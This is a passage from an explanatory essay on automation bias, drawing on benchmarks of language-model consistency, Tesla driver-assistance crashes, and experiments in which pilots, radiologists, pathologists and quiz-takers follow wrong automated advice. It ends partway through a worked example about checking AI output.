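*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that might change a name or the layout of an image. Every model answered every question six times.

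AI companies usually report how often a single answer is right. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer the same question correctly four times out of four, and how often it would do so for all four questions in a family, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on four tries at all four questions in a family |
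|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since 16 answers offer more chances to fail than one. Someone who asks a single question should go by the single-try figure. The stricter figure matters to a company that runs the same task thousands of times, or to anyone who assumes that a system that has just answered one question correctly will get a similar one right.

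That assumption often failed. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on only one of the four questions, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A user could therefore see 18 correct answers in a row and then get a wrong one to almost the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Across all 18 models, 78 of 108 tries at that question were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three questions combined.

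Asking a question again, a natural way to check an answer, worked least well with the best model. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and had a 97.9% chance of being right at least once in four. Almost all its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. The weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right on 68.7% of single tries and had an 83.6% chance of being right at least once in four, so its answers changed often enough to give an attentive user some warning.

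Many wrong answers were also hard to spot. When a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element about 40% of the time, and the model hedged or offered an alternative less than a fifth of the time. These shares are approximate because Kelly and colleagues used two AI models to classify the errors, and the two gave somewhat different figures.

The error rates in this test are probably higher than a typical user would encounter, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Such results also go out of date quickly because the systems change so fast. Of the 18 models tested, 16 came out after the team finished writing the questions in late July 2026, less than four months before the paper appeared.

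### The control problem

People who supervise a reliable system tend to become complacent or over-reliant, which some philosophers call the control problem. These philosophers argue that people watch a poor system closely because they expect it to fail, but leave a mostly reliable one unchecked. The danger is therefore greatest with systems that are good enough to be trusted but still make serious mistakes. People are also complacent about systems that are far better than a human expert, as most drivers are about their automatic transmission, but this hardly matters because such systems make so few errors.

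These philosophers conclude that, in high-stakes work, a system should replace a person only if it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human. If no system meets that standard for a whole job, an organisation can automate only the parts that a machine does almost perfectly and leave a person with real work to do on the rest. The philosophers also allow some use of systems with obvious flaws, as long as a person makes the same decision alongside the system and treats its output as one piece of evidence.

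The numbers below are invented to show how a better system could lead to worse results. Each system handles 1,000 cases, and a person working alone would make 12 errors.

| System's reliability | Errors it makes | Share of errors the person catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 98% | 20 | 20% | 16 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The 98% system is the worst of the three and worse than having no system, but this depends on how sharply vigilance falls. The system in the second row makes a fifth as many errors as the one in the first, so more errors go uncaught only if the share that the person misses rises more than fivefold. Here it rises eightfold, from 10% to 80%. If the person already missed half of the weaker system's errors, that share could at most double, and the more reliable system would be safer.

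The argument therefore holds only if people are very alert when they supervise weak systems, and the evidence for this is mixed. May and colleagues found in 1993 that people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, but still did worse than people who performed the task by hand. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, people also became complacent about a routine whose reliability was constantly low. Experiments have shown that people monitor reliable systems badly, but researchers have to measure each task separately to find out whether a particular improvement in reliability makes the combined result worse.

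The threshold is hard to apply because a system can be better than people on average but worse at some tasks. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' scores, but people and models struggled with different questions. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but was one of the models' weakest areas. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers.

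Supporters of the threshold accept that a system should beat people in each "subdomain" of a decision. This makes the standard more sensible but much harder to verify. If a job involves 20 kinds of case and each needs 99.9% reliability, testers need about 3,000 error-free results for each kind, or 60,000 in all. Rare kinds of case may not occur often enough to test.

An individual user sees too few cases to test a system that is nearly always right. The developer has the most data but also a reason to choose flattering comparisons, such as averaging over easy cases or using a tired novice as the human standard. An outside regulator has less reason to do this but may depend on the developer for the data.

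### Partly automated driving

Partly automated cars put ordinary consumers in the position of Bainbridge's operators. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) explains the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full automation in all conditions). At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the driver can look away in limited conditions but must take control when the car asks.

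Level 2 therefore removes most of the activity that keeps a driver attentive, while leaving the driver fully responsible. At 110 km/h, a driver who looks at an email for five seconds travels about 150 metres. The driver may then have only a second or two to work out what is happening and act, whereas Bainbridge's operators could take a quarter of an hour to get a feel for the plant.

Tesla has sold Level 2 systems under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The second name describes something close to Level 5, although Tesla's website tells drivers that they must supervise the system. CSET notes that Tesla's marketing suggests the car might drive itself. Owners don't have to pass a test, and they often learn what the system can do from experience or from software update notes. CSET cites research in which drivers began to misuse or misunderstand such systems after only a few encounters.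 In another study it cites, people who first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems, which may have been less capable.

People with inside knowledge of a system can still trust it too much. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot and wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails or calls, which he added was "not a recommended use". Within weeks, a driver died in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, after the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

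The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, later examined nearly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot had reportedly been in use. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. These findings place part of the responsibility on the manufacturer, because it can design against misuse that it can foresee.

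In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and acknowledged that the controls on its automatic steering "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It issued a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched the feature on, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. CSET reports that drivers could choose to ignore some of the new safety features. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked.

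Further investigations looked at the system's own mistakes as well as drivers' attention. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining about 2.4 million cars with Full Self-Driving after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million cars after reports that some had run red lights or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Sina's Chinese-language report *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six crashes, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

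Fatal crashes continued in 2026. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that a resident died when the car hit a house in Harris County, Texas, and that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using automated driving assistance. In October, Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on in a car that killed a man on the other side of a highway, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in federal records.

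A record that the system was on during a crash doesn't establish that it caused the crash or that the driver had stopped watching. The records Hill and Parkinson used were also partly redacted. To judge whether these cars are more or less dangerous than others, we would need to know not only the number of crashes but also how far the cars drove with the system on, what kinds of road they used and how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. Driver assistance may also prevent some crashes, which don't appear in such records.

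Owners can't tell from their own experience whether the system is safer than a human driver. By the rule of three, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with the system on and has no crash in ten years can rule out only crash rates above one in 40,000 miles. If human drivers crash once in 500,000 miles, the system could still be safer than they are or crash 12 times as often. Near misses provide more information, but only to drivers who are watching closely enough to notice them.

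Manufacturers have far more data, but fatal crashes are rare even in their data. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a system would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it was no worse. A major software update could make part of that record irrelevant.

Tesla has also begun to operate cars without a driver to monitor them. On 3 September 2026 it put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. They have no steering wheel, pedals or conventional mirrors, so passengers cannot take over. Tesla certified that the cars met federal vehicle safety standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the regulator opened an inquiry the same day into the process and data behind the certification, including how far it depended on treating some standards as inapplicable. Meeting those standards does not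 show that the cars drive better than a human, which is the threshold the control problem makes important.

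## How often do people follow automated advice that is wrong?

Experiments have found rates from about 7% to 100%, partly because researchers count different things. Suppose a decision aid gives 100 recommendations, ten of which are wrong, and its user follows six of those ten. The user has followed 60% of the wrong advice, but has done so in only 6% of all decisions. The 60% measures how well the user resists bad advice, while the 6% also depends on how often the aid is wrong.

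### A monitoring aid with known faults

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment that tested whether having an automated aid makes people miss problems they would otherwise notice. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed a waypoint on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond.

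The flights contained 100 events that called for a response. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six, so it was 94% reliable both at announcing events and in its instructions. Skitka had told students with the aid that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The students could therefore have caught any of its errors with one look at the relevant instrument.

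Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce. Students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six, so the events weren't hard to notice. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or about 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

Students with the aid still did better overall because the aid was right about the other 88 events. The table breaks down the average number of correct responses. The figures for wrong instructions are derived from the other results.

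| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Failed to announce it | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | About 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, its advantage would have disappeared once it failed on about 20 events in 100 instead of 12. This calculation treats all events as equally important, but a pilot missing an engine fire because of the aid would outweigh catching 11 more routine readings.

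### Can people over-rely on a system without over-trusting it?

When Skitka asked the students afterwards how often the aid had failed, their answers implied that it was only about 81% reliable at announcing events and 82% reliable in its instructions. They underestimated its reliability by 12 or 13 percentage points on each measure, yet they had still followed most of its wrong instructions. Their over-reliance therefore did not come from trusting the aid too much, at least if trust means an estimate of reliability.

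Misplaced trust therefore can't be the whole cause of over-reliance. The students already underestimated the aid, so a trainer who lowered their opinion of it to prevent these errors would have made that opinion less accurate. However, the students gave their estimates after the last flight and may have expected more of the aid before they saw it fail.

Trust still helps explain why some students made more errors than others. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer wrong instructions, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka's text describes this link the other way round, but a negative correlation means more suspicious students made fewer errors. A group can trust a system too little on average even when its more trusting members make the most mistakes.

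Following wrong instructions correlated more strongly with two other beliefs, at 0.59 and 0.66. One was that the aid helped the student respond more accurately, which was true on the whole. The other was that the aid let the student hand over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. Someone can believe that a system is wrong one time in five and still think they can leave the gauges to it. The correlations don't establish whether the beliefs came before the behaviour. Students who had followed the aid all session may have decided afterwards that it had been responsible.

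The students may also have grown complacent about the gauges because the joystick needed constant attention. But the students with the aid did not steer significantly better than those without it, and they found the experiment just as difficult, so any attention they shifted from the gauges to steering had little benefit.

### A robot that pointed away from the exit

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it perform badly. The robot first led each of 26 participants to a room, navigating poorly for about half of them. Artificial smoke then set off a fire alarm, and all 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it navigate poorly a few minutes earlier.

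Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a main experiment and smaller follow-up tests with a total of 42 volunteers, most of them college students. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. When it performed badly, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. After the alarm, it pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, although exit signs marked the doorway the volunteers had entered through.

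In some follow-up tests, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down, but people still followed it later. In others, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people did not leave the way they had come in, and some followed the robot's directions even though furniture blocked the room.

All 26 volunteers followed the robot, but the sample is so small that as many as 11% of similar people might refuse to, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not let them come to harm. On the other hand, people in real fires sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for a familiar entrance, so the robot seems to have overcome a strong habit.

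The researchers suggest that people may have treated the robot as an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. People may also have complied without thinking highly of the robot. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot's erratic behaviour made people think it less reliable and trustworthy but did not make them less willing to obey it. They carried out most of its requests, even those that damaged property or leaked information. People in Skitka's experiment also followed a machine despite their low opinion of it.

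### Do medical experts resist wrong advice?

Doctors know their task much better than students know simulated aircraft, and they have more reason to be careful. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard breast-imaging scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good record. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

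| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap of up to 60 points overstates the harm, because the radiologists had a suggestion for every reading. Correct suggestions helped them reach scores of about 80%, and they might have scored lower unaided. The system also made no errors at first, which would have encouraged trust, and was then wrong in 30% of the later cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the study did not use a real AI product.

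In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The median share of these cancers that readers found fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at the images from these 14 cases slightly less intently with the AI.

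False alarms affected readers differently. In the 14 cases where the AI wrongly marked something as suspicious, the share of healthy cases that readers recognised as healthy (specificity) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI, which had marked three areas. The AI scored each area 35 or less out of 100, and these low scores may have reassured readers. An expert can examine a marked area and dismiss it, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to prompt a closer look.

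The researchers deliberately included a high number of AI errors, in 28 of the 60 cases, so the test shows how readers respond to errors, not how many cancers AI causes a screening programme to miss or find.

Less experienced scan readers are more easily misled by false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. Experience removed the effect in this study but only reduced it in Dratsch's experiment. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports a study from Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice about a third of the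 time.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reported a much lower figure, 7%, for pathologists. They asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In 7% of the 560 assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after wrong advice. The 560 include assessments in which this error was impossible because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong alone.

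A rate of 7% per assessment is compatible with a high rate of following wrong advice, as some invented numbers show. If the AI had been wrong on 140 of the 560 assessments, and the experts working alone had been right on half of those, there would have been 70 chances to abandon a correct answer. The 7% amounts to about 39 errors, which would be 56% of those chances.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the pathologists moved towards the AI's estimate, whether or not it was right. The usual measure is the weight of advice, (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*), where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice. In a statistical model of the pathologists' answers, the AI's estimate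 had nearly as much influence as the pathologist's own.

Time pressure increased the AI's influence. Rushed experts did not abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The AI still improved the experts' overall performance, as the aid had improved the students'.

### What happens to "I don't know"

Following advice that turns out to be wrong may still be sensible if the system is usually right. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) separated the use of AI from its accuracy by choosing questions on which the advice would be wrong. They asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Few people describe such details online, so language models tend to invent them. Participants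 could consult one such model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time.

In five experiments, 3,132 people each faced the same six questions and could write "I don't know" or leave an answer blank. Some could ask an AI for advice and others could not. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. The figures were then 44% and 3%.

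The three later experiments also varied whether accuracy earned money. In the groups with money at stake, participants gained 10 US cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The fourth experiment added a reminder of these terms to every question. The fifth kept the reminders but showed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

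| Experiment | Money at stake? | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, they were correct 9.2% of the time across these experiments, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. If they had used the AI only when they would otherwise have said "I don't know", they would have got about as many right as people without it, so some must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

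Participants with AI were also much more confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. Without AI or money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 and 28% of responses were correct, so this group was very well calibrated on average if we read confidence as the expected percentage of correct answers. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and only 10% of responses were correct, a gap of 66 points.

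Money made people more careful. In the fourth experiment, people with money at stake asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. People with AI gave more correct answers when money was at stake in the third, fourth and fifth experiments. They also said "I don't know" more often in the fourth and fifth, but not significantly more often in the third. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would encourage "I don't know" less when AI was available, but the results did not support this. AI had a large effect and money a modest one, regardless of whether the other was present.

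Participants still gave answers that cost them money. In the fourth experiment, people without AI who were playing for money answered 27% of questions correctly, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, which comes to an average loss of 3 cents over six questions under the payment rule. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, an average loss of 36 cents. They would have lost nothing by saying "I don't know" to every question. But declining seems worthwhile only to someone who thinks their answer is less than 50% likely to be right, and people with AI were far more confident than that.

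Marcoccia and colleagues argue that reliance on such bad advice can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The advice they used was indeed unreliable, but participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone whose chatbot has answered most factual questions well has some reason to expect it to know the colour of a football shirt. The experiments show how easily wrong answers can displace people's own judgement, but not that each participant acted unreasonably given what they knew.

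The experiments also don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Better models, including GPT-5.5, were often right about five of the six questions. A right answer scored one point and a wrong answer lost one. If an AI is right with probability *q*, a person who always gives its answer therefore averages *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 per question. People without AI averaged 0.27 − 0.32 = −0.05 when they played for money in the fourth experiment, so always following the AI does better once *q* exceeds 47.5%. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, always giving its answer and never saying "I don't know" would have raised the average to 0.8.

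The finding most relevant to ordinary use is that when the AI was wrong, people rarely realised they didn't know the answer, and they felt surer than people who had received no advice. Nobody has yet tested whether advice reduces "I don't know" answers as much when the AI is usually right. The reduction would do less harm then, but people would also see fewer errors that might make them cautious.

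### People who reject good advice

Other experiments have found that people can also rely on algorithms too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Participants who had watched a forecasting algorithm perform were less willing to rely on it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, describes algorithm aversion as the opposite of automation bias.

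In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described "algorithm appreciation", in which participants moved their estimates further towards advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting experience.

Aversion and appreciation are compatible, because the people who showed aversion had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while those who showed appreciation had only been told where the advice came from. The results also depend on what the algorithm is compared with, since someone may prefer an algorithm to a stranger but still prefer their own judgement to both. Seeing an error does not always turn people against machines in particular. Participants in Rieger, Roesler and Manzey's experiments were no more forgiving of a human expert.

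### Are people and AI better together?

If people were good at telling right advice from wrong, a person working with an AI should do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations so that researchers can compare results from different tasks.

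On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better at the task than the person, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone, but when the person was better, it did 0.46 better than the person alone.

In one set of experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, an AI did so 73% of the time, and people with the AI did so 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%, which was better than either alone.

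Suppose a person is right with probability *H* and the AI with probability *A*. When they disagree, the person follows the AI a fraction *f* of the time, with no ability to tell which is right. The person's accuracy is then *fA* + (1 − *f*)*H*, which can never exceed the better of *A* and *H*. For the hotel reviews, 0.69 = 0.73*f* + 0.55(1 − *f*) gives *f* ≈ 0.78. This is the result we would expect if people had followed the AI in a random 78% of disagreements, and so had followed 78% of the wrong advice that contradicted them and rejected 22% of the right advice that did. With the birds, 90% is more than any such mixture could produce, so people must have had some ability to tell when the AI was right.

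Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments differed in many other ways. Most of them also tested choices among fixed options. When the task was to create something, such as text or images, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the average gain of 0.19 was not statistically significant.

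Most of these experiments predate today's AI systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from the 171 results, out of 1,955, that included a test of the AI alone.

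If people advised by an AI perform worse than the AI alone, that doesn't prove they trusted it too little. Someone who follows the AI in a random half of their disagreements will accept some bad advice and reject some good advice. To find out which error does more damage, researchers need to know what people believed before they saw the advice and how strongly they believed it.

### A quarter of the rational weight

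*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used data from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and stated their confidence. They then saw a response from GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, and gave a final answer. AI raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%, but they gave its evidence only 0.285 of the weight that an ideal reasoner would have.

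A worked example shows how a large gain can accompany so little weight on the AI's answer. The log-odds of an answer with probability *p* of being right are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If there are only two possible answers, and the worker and the AI have independent evidence, an ideal reasoner adds the AI's log-odds to the worker's when the two agree and subtracts them when they disagree. Suppose a worker is 70% sure (log-odds of 0.85) and an AI that is 90% reliable (log-odds of 2.20) disagrees. The result is 0.85 − 2.20 = −1.35, so the worker's answer has only a 21% chance of being right. But a worker who gives the AI 0.285 of its proper weight gets 0.85 − 0.63 = +0.22 and keeps the answer.

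This worker changes an answer only if less than about 65% sure of it, while an ideal reasoner would change it if less than 90% sure. Unsure workers gain a great deal from the AI, but fairly confident ones miss out on its help. Underweighting the AI's advice doesn't protect unsure people from its errors, because they switch whether it is right or wrong. The same person can therefore rely on a system too much on some questions and too little on others.

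When GPT-4o disagreed with them, workers followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, who could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. Giving the AI too little weight lowered workers' accuracy only when the AI was strong, and even then by much less than having AI had raised it.

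People can also count the same evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect. Suppose a tenant reads a web page that is right 80% of the time, then asks a chatbot, which gives the same answer because it relies on the same page. If the tenant treats the two as independent, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and confidence rises from 80% to 94%. But the chatbot has added no new evidence, so the answer is still only 80% likely to be right.

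Kong and colleagues worked out when double-counting makes people less accurate as well as overconfident. Let *τ*_H and *τ*_A measure how much evidence the human and the AI have, *λ* the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has, and *β* the weight the human gives the AI, where 1 is full weight. A person who ignores the overlap does worse with the AI than alone if

*τ*_A < *τ*_H(*β* + 2*λ* − 2) / *β*.

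In this model, an AI that shares 90% of its evidence with a person makes the person less accurate if they give its advice full weight and it has less than 80% as much evidence as they do. If they give the advice half weight, the threshold falls to 60%. Under-trust can therefore protect people from an AI that mostly repeats what they know, though the loss of accuracy it prevents may be small. For example, someone who is right 76% of the time alone falls to about 75% with an AI that has the same 90% overlap and is right 67% of the time.

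Double-counting evidence could have done little harm in the workers' data, because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that correlation neglect, or ignoring such overlap, does no harm when evidence doesn't overlap. The data were inconsistent with workers ignoring overlap completely, but weren't enough to determine how aware of it they were.

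Overlap may matter more in medicine, where a doctor and an AI often examine the same image. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and neglected the overlap with what they already knew. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, seem to have leaned heavily on the AI. One difference is that Agarwal's received probabilities, while Dratsch's received a single suggested rating from a system whose first ten answers had been correct.

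### Why people follow advice in one setting and resist it in another

People seem more likely to resist advice after committing to their own answer. The workers in Kong's study recorded an answer before they saw the AI's, and they gave the AI's too little weight. Marcoccia's participants could see the AI's answer before forming their own, and most had little knowledge with which to judge it. The order can't be the only factor, because Rosbach's pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and still gave the AI's nearly equal weight, though they may have forgotten their earlier answers by then.

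A conversation may also give people more chance to discover that an AI is wrong. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed more of the question-and-answer collection that Kong and colleagues used. They estimated that people who worked with GPT-4o changed a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of questions and a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6%. For Llama the figures were 25% and 12.3%. People did better with the AI than alone even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

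The result was different when people received advice with an explanation but could not reply. In a second dataset of 1,621 people, Riedl and Weidmann found that people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. They also achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement possible from always choosing correctly between themselves and the AI. The two datasets used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not explain all of the difference.

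Riedl and Weidmann also found that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, while Kong and colleagues found that they did worse. The results probably differ because the two teams scored the AI differently. Kong and colleagues counted only cases in which it gave a definite answer, and GPT-4o alone was right in 88% of those. Riedl and Weidmann counted all the questions, and it was right on 71%. A person can add a lot when the AI is vague, but less when it gives a clear answer that is usually right.

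Pressure seems to make people more likely to follow automated advice. Skitka's students had to steer while they watched the gauges, and Robinette's volunteers had a fire alarm sounding. An official with a long queue of cases may be under similar pressure. But pressure isn't necessary. Marcoccia's participants had nothing else to do, and the AI still raised their confidence far above their accuracy.

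People can learn when to resist automated advice only if they find out how it turned out, and even then they learn slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who saw an AI succeed or fail changed their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review and found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned whether their decisions had been right. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Most people who ask a chatbot a question likewise get a fluent explanation but no later feedback on whether it was correct.

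## How does passive acceptance distort the weighing of costs and benefits?

People who accept a system's output without checking it still notice the time it saves, but they notice far fewer of its errors. They therefore count nearly all of its benefits but only some of its costs when they judge whether it is worth using.

### A model of checking

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. A shop owner uses an AI system to sort 1,000 invoices into tax categories. The system saves *s* = $10 of work per invoice compared with sorting by hand, and it is right with probability *p*. An uncaught error costs *L* = $500 on average, perhaps in overpaid tax or a penalty. Checking an invoice takes *c* = $4 of the owner's time and catches *d* = 90% of errors.

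Compared with doing the work by hand, the value of using the system for one invoice is

*s* − (1 − *p*)*L* without checking, and

*s* − *c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* with checking.

Suppose the system is right 97% of the time. Without checking, each invoice is worth 10 − 0.03 × 500 = −$5. With checking, it is worth 10 − 4 − 0.03 × 0.1 × 500 = $4.50. Over 1,000 invoices, the owner gains $4,500 by checking and loses $5,000 by not checking.

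Now suppose the owner believes that the system is right 99.5% of the time. The same formulas then give the opposite advice.

| Reliability used in the sum | Value of 1,000 invoices with checking | Value of 1,000 invoices without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 97% (true) | +$4,500 | −$5,000 |
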